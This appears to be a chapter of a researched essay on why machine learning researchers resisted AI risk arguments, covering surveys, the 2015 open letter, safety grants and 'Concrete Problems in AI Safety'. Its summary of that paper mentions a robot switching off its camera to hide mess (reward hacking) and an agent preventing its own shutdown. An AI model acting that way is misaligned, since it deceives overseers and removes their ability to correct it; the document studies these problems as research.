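Researchers could be harsher in private. A blogger spent most of July 2017 asking researchers about superintelligence, and reported in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) that many did not know anyone was trying to reduce the risk. Those who did know mostly associated the effort with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI. One of them had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and said an old recruitment page of his was clearly the work of a crank.

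Yudkowsky had written the page in 2003, when he was 24. In it he warned that there might be only a few places for "nongeniuses" and said he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful". The researcher, who had such a doctorate, disliked the page and everything else they connected with Yudkowsky, including effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. For this one person, at least, an objection to Yudkowsky had spread to arguments that other people were making.

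The blogger's other interviews produced more objections to substance. According to *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), researchers who knew of MIRI's mathematical work were generally negative about it because they did not believe theory could make progress without real systems to test it on. Littman, the Brown University computer scientist, said the AI risk community's deductions were consistent with one another, but nobody had checked them against the world. He argued that if nobody can tell whether such work is progress, it probably isn't. This objection would apply equally to a famous professor's theorems. It is a criticism of one way to study the problem and leaves open whether the problem is real.

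The pseudonymous physicist quoted in *Tumblr on MIRI* made the most detailed attack on MIRI's record. He called MIRI "primarily a fanfic and blog-post producing organization" and counted six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in its entire history. He wrote that most physics students individually publish that much in about half the time. Hardly anyone outside MIRI and Bostrom's institute cited the papers, and the celebrities who endorsed the cause had published little or nothing in computer science. He thought that popular books would not get researchers' attention, and that the best thing Russell could do for MIRI was to publish a well-received technical result with Yudkowsky in a good journal.

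Scott Alexander, who had once done odd jobs for MIRI, replied that it had concentrated on outreach until 2013 and had only recently turned to mathematics. Five of its researchers had doctorates in mathematics or computer science or were working towards one, and Russell and Norvig's textbook cited one of Yudkowsky's papers. Alexander added that there was no journal for papers on what would happen after an intelligence explosion. Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book, wrote that the subject had mostly been confined to conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books. The critic was right that the output was small, but part of the objection to venue was circular, because researchers ignored the subject when it was missing from their journals, and it was missing partly because so few of them worked on it.

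Alexander also quoted MIRI's plan for 2014, in which MIRI reported that AI researchers were starting to ask, "what is the technical research agenda?" and what they and their students could do. MIRI had an interest in reporting this, but it fits what Russell told GiveWell. These researchers already thought the problem looked important but lacked something to work on.

The most personal remarks about Bostrom and Yudkowsky came from people who withheld their names or whose names the reports omit. Brooks and LeCun criticised credentials openly, but they were discussing celebrities such as Hawking and Kurzweil. A low opinion of Bostrom or Yudkowsky may therefore have mattered more than the public record suggests, though a handful of anonymous comments cannot show how common it was.

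In one early interview, by contrast, the objections were all to the substance of the argument. In February 2014 GiveWell asked Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, about the threat from extremely intelligent AI. The question referred to Russell and Norvig's textbook, which was as respected as any source in the field. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), Mitchell answered that the risk was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years and that computer viruses and privacy were more serious. He added that researchers had few incentives to build a dangerous system, though he did think the question deserved at least a little thought.

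### When such objections are fair

Researchers cannot read everything, and an author's expertise is a sensible guide to what to read first. As an invented example, suppose a researcher has time for four books a year from outside her own work, and that three in ten books by recognised experts are worth reading, compared with one in twenty by outsiders. On average, four books by experts would include 1.2 good ones, and four by outsiders only 0.2. She would be right to choose the experts, even though she would miss every good book by an outsider.

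It is also reasonable to ask for a test, because people can argue indefinitely about a claim that no observation could count against. Brooks imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who would not know how it worked and so could not tell what it was unable to do. Newton might guess that it ran for ever or turned lead into gold. Brooks thought people talked about future AI in the same way, and that an argument about a machine with no known limits is "a faith-based argument, not a scientific argument". Conitzer made the point more gently, saying that scientists can make reasonable predictions about asteroids or global warming over a century, so it is natural to want the same for AI.

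Brooks's criticism works against anyone who answers every doubt by saying that a superintelligence would find a way. It is less effective against Russell's version, part of which researchers could already test in 2016 by giving a simple program an objective that left something out and seeing what the program did.

The reply to all these objections is that a rule for choosing what to read cannot show whether an unread argument is true. The imaginary researcher doesn't know which of the outsiders' books is the good one, and her rule doesn't account for how much the subject would matter if the author were right. Once she has read the book, the author's credentials should matter much less, because she can check most of the reasoning herself. If she hasn't read it, she can honestly say that she hasn't looked into the matter, but she has no basis for telling a reporter that there is nothing to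 worry about.

According to *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), GiveWell began by trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments. It contacted senior researchers, attended a conference on the subject and searched for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for. It found most of what it read unconvincing, and agreed with Russell that many critics were discussing conscious machines with bad feelings rather than machines with badly specified objectives. GiveWell was an outsider, though two machine learning researchers advised it. Its finding is what one would expect if many critics had decided, perhaps reasonably, that the original argument was not worth their time, and had then responded to the version in the newspapers.

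## What researchers said when they were surveyed

Ng, LeCun, Brooks and Etzioni were a few famous people answering reporters, and their colleagues may have held different views. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, Grace (2017) made the same point about quotations from worried researchers.

Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, and four colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo's victory. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. They paid people to take part, left the subject out of the invitation and gave each person a random selection of the questions.

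The researchers who ran the survey were not neutral. Three of them, including Grace, had posts at Bostrom's institute, and Dafoe and Russell later wrote the reply to Etzioni. But they asked about risk directly, which Etzioni had not done in his survey of AAAI fellows.

### How far the dates moved with the question

Researchers who had to name a year gave a median of 40 years until a 50 per cent chance of HLMI, which fits LeCun's "decades" much better than Ng's "hundreds of years". But Grace and colleagues put a very similar question to another group in terms of jobs. These respondents first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of a job that would be among the last to go, and finally gave dates for all occupations. AI Impacts lists the median answers in years from 2016:

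| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| The job of AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| All occupations | 50 | 90 | 200 |

The dates by which researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI and of the automation of all occupations were 50 years apart, even though a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job. The difference was even larger among researchers asked for the probability by a fixed year. For 20 years ahead, the median was 10 per cent for HLMI and 0.01 per cent for all occupations.

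This makes it hard to say whether Ng's view on timing was typical of his field. A researcher who thought about tasks would probably have found his "hundreds of years" far too long, while one who went through a list of jobs might have found it only a little high. The combined forecasts also varied by where researchers had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in North America gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 74 years, while those who had studied in Asia gave it an even chance within 30.

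Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive varied enormously, yet more than half of the respondents guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date. A researcher who told a reporter that everyone in the field thought human-level AI was far off could easily have been honestly mistaken.

### The answers on Russell's argument

For the questions about risk, respondents read the core of Russell's 2014 comment on Edge.org, attributed to him. The excerpt did not mention paperclips or the intelligence explosion. Respondents then judged whether the argument pointed at an important problem.

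| Is it an important problem? | Share |
|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% |
| Yes, moderately important | 31% |
| Yes, very important | 34% |
| Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% |

They also compared the value of working on it "today" with that of other problems in AI.

| Value of working on it today | Share |
|---|---|
| Much lower | 22% |
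| Lower | 41% |
| About the same | 28% |
| Higher | 7% |
| Much higher | 1.4% |

So 70 per cent thought the problem at least moderately important, but only 36 per cent thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. If the same people answered both questions, many of them must have accepted the problem and still ranked it low. The 70 per cent who called it important and the 63 per cent who called it less valuable add up to more than everyone, so the two groups must overlap by at least

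70% + 63% − 100% = 33%.

The 30 per cent who rejected the problem's importance can therefore account for less than half of the low ratings. At least a third of the sample accepted that Russell had identified a real problem of some importance, but thought that AI researchers had more valuable work to do for now.

This third was not necessarily inconsistent. Almost all of them may have ticked "moderately important", and it is sensible to leave such a problem until later if a field has more pressing ones. Since 39 per cent chose one of the two highest ratings for importance, the gap nearly disappears if "moderately important" no longer counts as acceptance. These figures don't show that most researchers saw a grave danger and ignored it.

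On his blog Slate Star Codex in 2017, Scott Alexander suggested, charitably, that researchers found the problem plausible but saw little point in working on it yet. He also suggested, less charitably, that some of them were like the many people who agree that the money they spend on luxuries would do more good as a gift to the poor, but don't give it away because that would be hard and would make them "look really weird". Alexander disclosed that Katja Grace, who led the survey, was his girlfriend.

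Fear of looking weird is a poor explanation of these answers, because the survey was confidential and asked about the value of the work, not who would volunteer for it. That fear could explain why a researcher who valued the work did not do it. Dislike of the people making the argument doesn't explain the answers well either. The respondents read an undramatic summary by Russell, a respected computer scientist, and 63 per cent still rated work on the problem as less valuable than work on other problems. However, Grace and colleagues did not show anyone the same text under Bostrom's name, so the answers cannot show how much Russell's name helped.

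Objections about timing and priority fit the responses better. The word "today" in the question allowed for both, so we can't distinguish respondents who thought the work premature from those who cared more about other problems. Few seem to have ranked it low because they expected the problem to solve itself, since only 26 per cent thought it easier than other problems in AI and 33 per cent thought it harder.

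More researchers agreed with the sceptics about the intelligence explosion, and doubts like Bengio's and Chollet's were common in the field. Respondents read a short argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Half of them gave the argument at most a 40 per cent chance of being broadly correct, and only 29 per cent gave it more than 60 per cent. Respondents also gave a median 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI.

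But few respondents were as confident as Ng had been in using the word "phantom". Asked to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, the median respondent gave 5 per cent to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" and 20 per cent to "extremely good". Nearly half wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and 11 per cent wanted a lower one. The survey defined safety research broadly, though, to include making algorithms easier to understand and studying public policy, so someone could support more of it without accepting Russell's argument.

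### What researchers thought other people had misunderstood

Grace and colleagues also asked how far people's concerns about AI were due to "misunderstandings of AI research", and which misunderstandings were most important. Of the 118 people who received this question, 74 described at least one. One person sorted the descriptions into categories and another checked the result.

The category counts add up to 102, so some answers must have carried several labels. They can be regrouped by the kind of objection they resemble:

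| What people get wrong | Categories and counts | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| How advanced AI is | Distance from general AI at the present rate (13), distance from open-ended ability (9), other overestimates of the state of the art (10) | 32 |
| How AI would behave | Control over people or conflict with them (11), human-like or sentient AI (6), sudden events (5), AI going outside its programming (5), confusing intelligence with something else (4) | 31 |
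| Where they get their ideas | Fiction (7), poor reporting (5) | 12 |
| Effects on society | People becoming obsolete (7), too little concern about systemic risks (2) | 9 |
| How far away strong AI is, in the other direction | Overestimating the distance (2) | 2 |
| Everything else | Other ignorance of AI (4), other (12) | 16 |

Because the labels overlapped, the 32 about exaggerated progress came from between 13 and 32 people, and the 12 about fiction and reporting came from between 7 and 12. More respondents therefore complained about exaggerated progress than about films and newspapers.

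There are almost as many labels about behaviour as about progress. Some cover objections to claims that Russell and Bostrom did make, such as the claim that people and machines could come into conflict. Others, such as sentience, match the confusion that Muehlhauser kept finding in the sceptics' remarks. The answers are therefore better evidence that researchers objected to the substance of the arguments in general than that they objected to timing in particular.

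These answers are weak evidence about what kept the respondents themselves away from AI risk arguments. The question was about other people's fears and invited corrections of fact. A researcher who had ignored *Superintelligence* because a philosopher wrote it would have had no reason to mention that here. Anyone who blamed the newspapers was describing why the public was worried, which is different from saying that the newspapers had put researchers off. Given the question, it is hardly surprising that none of the categories concerns the credentials of the people giving the warnings.

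### Other samples, before and after

Bostrom's figures for highly cited researchers came from a larger survey that he conducted with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the answers of 170 respondents from four very different groups, including people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the survey, "extremely bad" meant an existential catastrophe.

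| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom reported that the experts they surveyed put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. Two-thirds of those experts came from the philosophy and AGI conferences, which Müller, Bostrom or both had organised. The most cited authors surveyed put the chance at about one in five.

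Mainstream researchers in this sample expected human-level AI only ten years later than the enthusiasts did, but they were much more confident that it would turn out well. The two groups' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by as much as a factor of four. The sceptics' public remarks would suggest that the groups disagreed more about timing, since the sceptics talked so much about how far away human-level AI was. Mainstream researchers still put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 per cent, which is far from dismissing the risk.

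In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, suspected that the AGI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey had skewed the predicted dates earlier. In January and February 2017, he put Müller and Bostrom's question to 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of The Conversation who had clicked through from an article about a program that beat top poker players.

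The median year by which the AI authors expected a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 2061, and for the roboticists it was 2065. The readers' median was 2039, almost exactly the overall median of Müller and Bostrom's experts. For a 90 per cent chance, the medians were 2109 for the AI authors, 2118 for the roboticists and 2060 for the readers.

Walsh's figures support the sceptics' complaint that the public expected human-level AI too soon. Interested members of the public expected it more than two decades earlier than researchers did. But the same figures also place Ng and Brooks far from the typical view in their own fields. Brooks had said it would be centuries before machines had intentions of their own, while the median roboticist gave even odds that machines would do most jobs as well as a typical person within 50 years. These may not be the same milestone. Walsh also asked only about jobs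 and dates, so his respondents could have agreed with Ng about everything else.

Müller and Bostrom report that the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. This was before Bostrom or Yudkowsky had written anything, so a good deal of the disagreement must have had causes other than *Superintelligence* or MIRI.

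At a 2006 conference marking 50 years since the first AI workshop, 41 per cent of those who voted said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would take more than 50 years. The question was stricter than later ones because it covered every aspect, and the audience included a few theoreticians. Still, the result suggests that researchers who formed their views of the field before deep learning would have found Ng's timescale ordinary.

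### Who chose not to answer

People who think a subject is silly may not fill in a questionnaire about it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for criticizing AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he wouldn't think of responding to theirs. He called it biased and a waste of time because, he said, any discussion of imminent superintelligence "shows no understanding of the failure of all work in AI."

In their letter to the 100 most cited authors, Müller and Bostrom wrote that the answers would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, which they named, so some of the 71 who did not reply may have been avoiding Bostrom or his subject. They also chose 28 non-respondents at random from two of their groups and pressed them by email to answer, but only three did. Two of these were highly cited authors who expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, but two people are too few to tell us much.

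Grace and colleagues avoided part of this problem by keeping their invitation vague. They also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents, who had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and had spent longer in the field (11.1 years against 8.6). They describe these differences as small, but the differences matter here because Ng, LeCun, Brooks and Etzioni were all senior and highly cited, and the survey somewhat underrepresents people like them. Among respondents, neither seniority nor citations predicted the date a person gave for HLMI. The paper does not report whether either predicted answers on Russell's argument.

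A rough calculation shows how different the silent researchers would have to be. Let *x* be the share of non-respondents who would have called Russell's problem at least moderately important. With a response rate of 21.5 per cent, the share among everyone invited is

0.215 × 70% + 0.785 × *x*.

The overall share stays above half unless the share among non-respondents is below about 45 per cent, which would make them at least 25 points more sceptical than the people who answered. That is possible, but the invitation was vague, so sceptics had little reason to stay away.

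Later checks suggest the same. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, covers several reruns of the survey. In 2022 she sent invitations under different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford, Bostrom's institute and MIRI, and some with none. She found no systematic difference in response rates. This is some evidence that, at least in 2022, MIRI's name did not put many people off answering a questionnaire. It was not a careful experiment, because she was trying to get more replies and changed other things at the same time.

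In 2024 she provided a link where people who declined the survey could explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected from such research. One worry was that attention to long-term risks would distract from "systemic problems". Ng had told Quora readers something similar.

### The same questions in 2023

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers from six leading venues, 15 per cent of those contacted, took part in the latest published survey in the series. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues kept most of the 2016 wording, including Russell's argument, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Researchers from the two original conferences and the four new venues gave similar answers, so the larger pool probably doesn't explain the changes.

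| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI (combined forecast) | 2061 | 2047 |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important | 39% | 54% |
| The problem is harder than others in AI | 33% | 57% |
| Society should give safety research a higher priority | 48% | 70% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |

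By 2023, researchers were noticeably more willing to call the problem important, but they still did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. They were therefore still accepting the problem without prioritising it after Bostrom and Musk had ceased to be its best-known advocates. Respondents had also seen the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters on AI safety, so they may have rated the problem as more important because of better evidence, more respectable messengers or both.

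Researchers also rated how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. False information came top, with 86 per cent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh for extreme concern, below inequality and biased decisions. That ordering is consistent with Ng's view, but more than 30 per cent chose substantial or extreme concern for each of the eleven.

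Many researchers also still believed that the public was confused about AI. In 2023, 55 per cent of respondents attributed people's concerns about AI "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Almost the same share said Russell's problem was at least very important. A researcher could hold both views, but would have had a chance to express only the first if a reporter asked about killer robots.

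Critics have objected to how people use the 5 per cent figure for extremely bad outcomes. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* followed headlines in January 2024 about a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Respondents may also be bad at expressing very small probabilities. In a separate study that AI Impacts discusses, people who saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X" gave chances of extinction almost a million times lower. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results, since many respondents gave 10 per cent or more. It also found the same median of 5 per cent among people who had hardly thought about the subject, so the figure was not due to enthusiasts for AI safety.

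A more open question, "What worries you most about AI?", produced different results. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) put it to more than 4,000 AI researchers in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, because they wondered whether a few powerful voices in the public debate were representative. The full title of the team's own account, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, includes the answer "Our survey suggests not". AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4 per cent, so the people who replied may not be typical of AI researchers.

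The two sets of results need not conflict. A researcher who thinks Russell's problem is very important but misinformation is more urgent would name misinformation as their greatest worry. An open question also measures what comes to mind first, and researchers who had just read Russell's argument would be more likely to think of it. Researchers don't usually read the argument before choosing a project, so their answers to the open question may better predict what they work on, even if they reveal less about whether they would accept the argument.

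## What happened when the author, venue or wording changed

In early January 2015, about 70 researchers met for three days in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the meeting, kept reporters away so that people could talk freely. On 11 January it released an open letter. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) described the signatories as top AI researchers from industry and academia. Researchers could sign the letter to support work on AI safety without agreeing with Musk or Bostrom about anything else. If they had been staying away because of who was making the arguments and the tone they used, many of them should have signed.

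### The open letter of January 2015

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) appeared in the winter issue of the AAAI's magazine. By then, nearly 7,000 people had signed the accompanying open letter, and the count later passed 11,000.

The letter is short and mostly cheerful. The signatories wrote that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and that researchers should learn how to gain such benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The sentence closest to Russell's argument is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention superintelligence or extinction, but a longer document attached to it covers loss of control over advanced AI, along with many other topics.

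LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Etzioni are on the list of prominent signatories accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Ng is not on that list or among the earliest signatories printed in the magazine, though he could be one of the thousands of other signatories.

| Researcher | Among the listed signatories? | Public remarks around that time |
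|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Yes | Intelligence does not bring autonomy with it, and there is no reason to worry "just now" |
| Hinton | Yes | None widely quoted |
| Bengio | Yes | Researchers would be baffled if they could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse |
| Etzioni | Yes | The popular fear of AI confuses intelligence with autonomy |
| Ng | No | Worrying about evil AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars |

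Researchers could sign the letter calling for safety research without taking back anything they had said. LeCun could think that human-level AI was far off and still want AI systems to do what people want. Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix of Vicarious signed in the same month that their company told Popular Science that superintelligence would not appear suddenly. Bengio and LeCun had recently signed when Ng wrote on Google+ that they had criticised the hype about killer robots, and his description of them was still accurate.

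People disagreed at once about what the signatures meant. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Bart Selman, who had helped write the letter, said its purpose was to calm the hysteria in the press and raise nearer concerns, such as a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data. He said people could worry about an AI takeover, "but it's not that big of a worry for us", though he thought a few people should try to define the problem. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence.

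Musk took the letter differently. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying that leading AI researchers considered AI safety important and that he agreed with them. He then gave the institute $10 million. The Popular Science reporter added a note to his article admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence.

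GiveWell was unsure whether the signatories had meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. It saw reason to prepare either way, because either experts were taking the problem seriously or the people best placed to examine it were failing to do so. That reasoning may be sensible for a funder, but it does not show what the signatories believed.

The list also included Musk, Hawking, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but the sceptics may have signed before those names were there, so their signatures don't necessarily show that they were comfortable with the company. According to an editor's note in the AAAI's magazine, the names appear in the order in which people signed. LeCun is 11th and Etzioni 15th, while Musk is 37th, Bostrom 45th and Yudkowsky 48th. But nearly all of the first 35 people worked in AI, so the organisers may instead have arranged the list to put researchers at the top.

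The letter is weak evidence about the AI risk argument because it barely contained the argument. Its wording was so different that someone who rejected every step of Bostrom's reasoning could sign it in good conscience, and signing took only a minute. The letter does show that most of the best-known sceptics had no objection to safety research as such, at least when described in ordinary technical language.

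### Who applied for Musk's money

Writing a grant proposal takes much more effort than signing a letter. The institute invited proposals soon after Musk's gift. By the end of March it had received about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million, according to *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015). Reviewers asked for full proposals from roughly the strongest quarter.

On 1 July the institute announced 37 winning projects, which were to share about $7 million. About $6 million of this came from Musk's gift. Open Philanthropy, then a project of GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. About one applicant in eight succeeded, and the average award was about $190,000.

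These numbers show that many researchers were willing to work under the heading of safe and beneficial AI, but the heading was very broad. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes projects on legal liability, autonomous weapons and the economy. Some projects dealt directly with superintelligence. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received money to study how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and Bostrom received $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total, for a research centre on AI strategy.

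Conitzer, who later described the field's reluctance in his essay on Bostrom's talk, received $200,000 (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*). He proposed to build a system that makes moral judgements. Most AI systems choose actions only by their consequences, whereas people also care about rights, promises, motives and roles such as being a parent. His team planned to identify these factors from moral philosophy, psychological surveys and machine learning, then use game theory to work out how a system should weigh them when they conflict. The project is relevant to Russell's problem because a machine that ignores promises leaves out something people care about. The project would also have made sense to someone who had never heard of the AI risk argument.

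Dietterich's project was closer to an existing problem in machine learning. A system can plan for risks its designers have listed, but may act badly when something happens that they never imagined. He wanted to develop algorithms that would detect such surprises, act cautiously and ask people for help. Vardi had received $69,000 from the same programme for a conference or teaching project on AI and the future of work. He still objected to Bostrom's talk in Phoenix and criticised the argument that had inspired much of the programme.

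Deep learning researchers seem to have been less involved. GiveWell reported in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that topics such as deep learning were somewhat under-represented among the winners, and that some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn between the two rounds. GiveWell did not learn why. One possible reason is that the institute had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which made a long proposal hardly worth the effort for a large laboratory. Some applicants were also unsure which kinds of research qualified.

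GiveWell called this the first formal request for proposals in the field, so there was no earlier round, without Musk or without the open letter, to compare it with. The three hundred applicants may have already been interested but lacked funding, may have become interested because of the letter, or may simply have applied because academics usually apply for money. Conitzer observed that AI researchers were short of funds, which makes the last explanation hard to dismiss.

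### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 six machine learning researchers, three of them at Google, made a much more direct attempt to bring the subject into their field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is about accidents, which they define as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from badly designed AI systems. They illustrate five kinds of problem with an imaginary office cleaning robot.

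| Problem | How the robot might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | It switches off its camera, so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | It cannot ask about every object, and throws away something valuable |
| Safe exploration | It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | It cleans an office with methods it learned in a factory |

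Side effects and reward hacking come from a misspecified objective. Oversight is difficult when the designer can recognise good behaviour but cannot practically check it often enough. In the last two cases, the objective may be fine, but the robot has not yet learned enough about its surroundings.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" kept the central idea of Russell's version. It said that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may implicitly "express indifference over other aspects", and that an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny gain. It also said that such problems were likely to matter more as AI became more capable and autonomous.

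They dropped nearly everything else, including any argument for an intelligence explosion or human extinction. The paper has little on instrumental goals beyond a brief mention of an agent that prevents people from shutting it down and a discussion of penalising agents for gaining influence. They cited Bostrom's book as an example of "extreme scenarios", which they said were unnecessary for discussing accidents and could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They listed his institute and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community". On the day the paper was published, Olah (2016) called most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*.

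In return, readers got problems that they could start on. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for carrying a box across the room and loses 0.01 points for each second it takes. Going through the vase takes 10 seconds and going round it takes 12, so the robot scores 0.90 if it breaks the vase and 0.88 if it doesn't. The designer could forbid it to break vases, but the room contains many other fragile things. A more general remedy is to give the robot

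score = task reward − *λ* × *D*,

where *D* measures how much the room has changed and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. If a broken vase counts as one unit of change, any *λ* above 0.02 makes the longer route better, and the same penalty protects a lamp or a laptop.

*D* is hard to define. If it is the difference between the room now and the room at the start, the robot will have a reason to stop people from moving the chairs. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Doing nothing is also hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while holding a heavy box may drop it. A graduate student could test several definitions in a simulated room without having an opinion about superintelligence.

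Such an experiment also gives at least some evidence about how hard it would be to build LeCun's guardrails into an objective. But it gives no evidence about the intelligence explosion, so the paper did not meet Dietterich's request for ways to test that idea.

Dario Amodei, who had worked at Ng's company Baidu before he joined Google, said in an interview that August that AI researchers had responded to the paper even more positively than he had expected (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). Etzioni had told a reporter that "these are the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought that people like Etzioni had largely objected to vagueness, because they could not see how anyone would work on the problem. The paper described it in a way that let a researcher "sit down and write a paper on it".

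Etzioni approved of both the people and the questions, so his sentence doesn't show whether he would have liked the same questions from Bostrom, or an essay about paperclips from the same six authors. Amodei's explanation gives more weight to substance, and he had talked to many of the researchers concerned, but he was explaining the success of his own paper.

He also said nobody had told him that such work should not happen. Some researchers thought it was somebody else's job, and he accepted this because research depends on specialisation. He thought too few people had been working on safety a year earlier and that the number was now rising, though he gave no figures. Several people had approached him since his recent move to OpenAI.

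Later authors used the paper. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark and describes later work on side effects, including a set of simple simulated worlds in which an agent should reach its destination without doing anything irreversible. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still introduces safety with the paper's list and robot. Both works are about the risks or ethics of AI, so they are good evidence that the paper shaped safety research, but not that it won over researchers who had been avoiding the subject.

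Its authors had not been sceptics either. Amodei had found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing thought-provoking. He and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford had advised Open Philanthropy on AI risk. Steinhardt and Paul Christiano of Berkeley had signed the open letter, and one of the 2015 grants supported Christiano's work on the paper.

So many things changed at once that the success of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not show what had kept researchers away. Its authors had credentials that Bostrom lacked, and it was a technical paper, not a popular book. It discussed accidents with present or near-future systems, so the objection that the danger was too distant no longer applied. It listed experiments, which addressed Ng's complaint that he did not know how to work productively on the problem. It also claimed much less than Bostrom had, which left less to object to. AlphaGo's victory and the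 new grants may have helped too.

At four White House meetings on AI that summer, Conn noticed that researchers insisted people should discuss only short-term issues, but often raised problems of control, transparency and bias when they described their own work. This makes the separation even harder. The researchers may have been avoiding a label more than the problems themselves. It is equally possible that they saw a real difference between controlling today's software and controlling a superintelligence, and that Conn, who worked for the Future of Life Institute, was too quick to treat them as the same.

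### Eight introductions to AI safety, rated by conference authors

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns tried to find out more systematically what machine learning researchers liked to read about AI safety. Gates explained that they picked authors at random from three leading 2021 conferences. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports the main results from 28 people, with one or two more for some items. The researchers read or watched eight introductions, which took about three and a half hours in total. They rated each one on seven-point scales for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

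The table gives the overall order of preference and the session in which people met each item.

| Place | Item | Author | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "More Is Different for AI", introduction and three posts | Jacob Steinhardt | 2 |
| 2 | A talk on what AI researchers think about AI risk | Vael Gates | 6 |
| 3 | An essay urging language researchers to engage with safety | Sam Bowman | 1 |
| 4 | "Frequent arguments about alignment" | John Schulman | 7 |
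| 5 | "Of Myths and Moonshine" | Stuart Russell | 1 |
| 6 | A talk on current alignment research | Paul Christiano | 5 |
| 7 | "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | Ajeya Cotra | 4 |
| 8 | A talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI | Joe Carlsmith | 3 |

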